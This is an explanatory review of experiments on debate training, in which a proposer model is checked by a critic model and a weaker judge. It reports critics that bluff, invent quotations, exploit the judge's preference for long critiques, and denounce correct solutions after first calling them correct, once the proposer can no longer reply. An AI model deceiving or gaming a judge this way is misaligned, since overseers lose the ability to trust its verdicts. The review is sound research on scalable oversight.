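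Slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much this matters. The researchers also calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The version with a critic had not adopted the impersonation trick even late in training, which is further evidence that the critic helped.

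Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

A reply from the proposer made no difference with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Under these conditions, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a reply made the weakened judge more accurate, and the model solved nearly as many problems as it had with the standard judge and no reply. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the gain didn't come from good debating.

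The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

In a further test, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly. Another version, trained just to say whether a solution was correct, learned to do this reasonably well, which suggests that the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from. This result counts somewhat against the view that truth has a natural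 advantage in debate, at least with judges like this one.

### Critics that win with false objections

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that went less well. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with a reply round, it first said the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

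Yet the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate, eventually surpassing those of a model trained without a critic. This is possible because training can work as long as right solutions receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and that 90% of solutions are right. The judge's verdict is then correct only 18.5% of the time, but a right solution is still twice as likely to be rewarded. Such a judge could help train a model but would be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

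Wells and colleagues blame two features of their debates: the critic benefited only when the judge rejected the solution, and it always spoke last. But both were also true of the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge still performed well, so other differences must matter too.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
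| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | The model had much to learn | The model could already solve most |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speaker | Critic, except with a reply round | Critic |
| Training runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One for each version |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. If a model already solves most of them, a critic has few real errors to find, and inventing some may be its easiest way to win. The length limit probably also matters, since their own critic dominated when it had no limit. Wells and colleagues tried two judges, and the stronger one also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly, so a better judge may only delay the problem. These explanations are hard to separate because each version was run only once.

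Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They have not yet shown that either change works, and a critic might respond by finding a subtler way to mislead.

### Choosing a procedure

Evidence is thin on some of the practical questions facing an institution that wants to use a critic, such as whether the judge should compare solutions side by side. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once and rewarded the better one, expecting this to make the judge harder to fool. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Kim and Khashabi had found side-by-side comparison helpful, but they tested how a judge handles a single objection, whereas Kenton and colleagues' model was learning from thousands of verdicts.

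It is also unclear whether the critic should learn alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics were no improvement over having no critic. But in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, which selected answers instead of training a model, optimising the critic made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that institutions first test the critic and the judge on the new kind of task, whatever procedure they choose. This requires questions with known answers, which may be easier than the questions the institution needs help with.

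| Design choice | What the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging side by side or after a challenge | Side by side for a single appeal: Kim and Khashabi's models abandoned fewer right answers, though they also corrected fewer wrong ones. One solution at a time for training. | **One study** for each use |
| One critique or several rounds | One critique if the judge is capable. Replies helped the weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues, and Arcadia Alignment found that extra rounds limited judge hacking. | Several studies |
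| Voting before discussion | Voting first. Forced agreement lowered accuracy in the model panels of Carro and colleagues, and discussion erased useful dissent in Shu's experiment. A mixed panel of seven models did gain from discussion. | Two studies, but only **one study** of debates |
| Auditing critic and judge beforehand | Checking that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and that the judge verifies criticisms. Elasky and colleagues found gains only where both held. | **One study**, with five pairs of models |
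| Recording changes by direction | Counting corrective and corrupting changes separately instead of reporting one flip rate. | Several studies, and simple arithmetic |
| Limiting the critic's length | A limit of up to 150 words during training. | **One study** |
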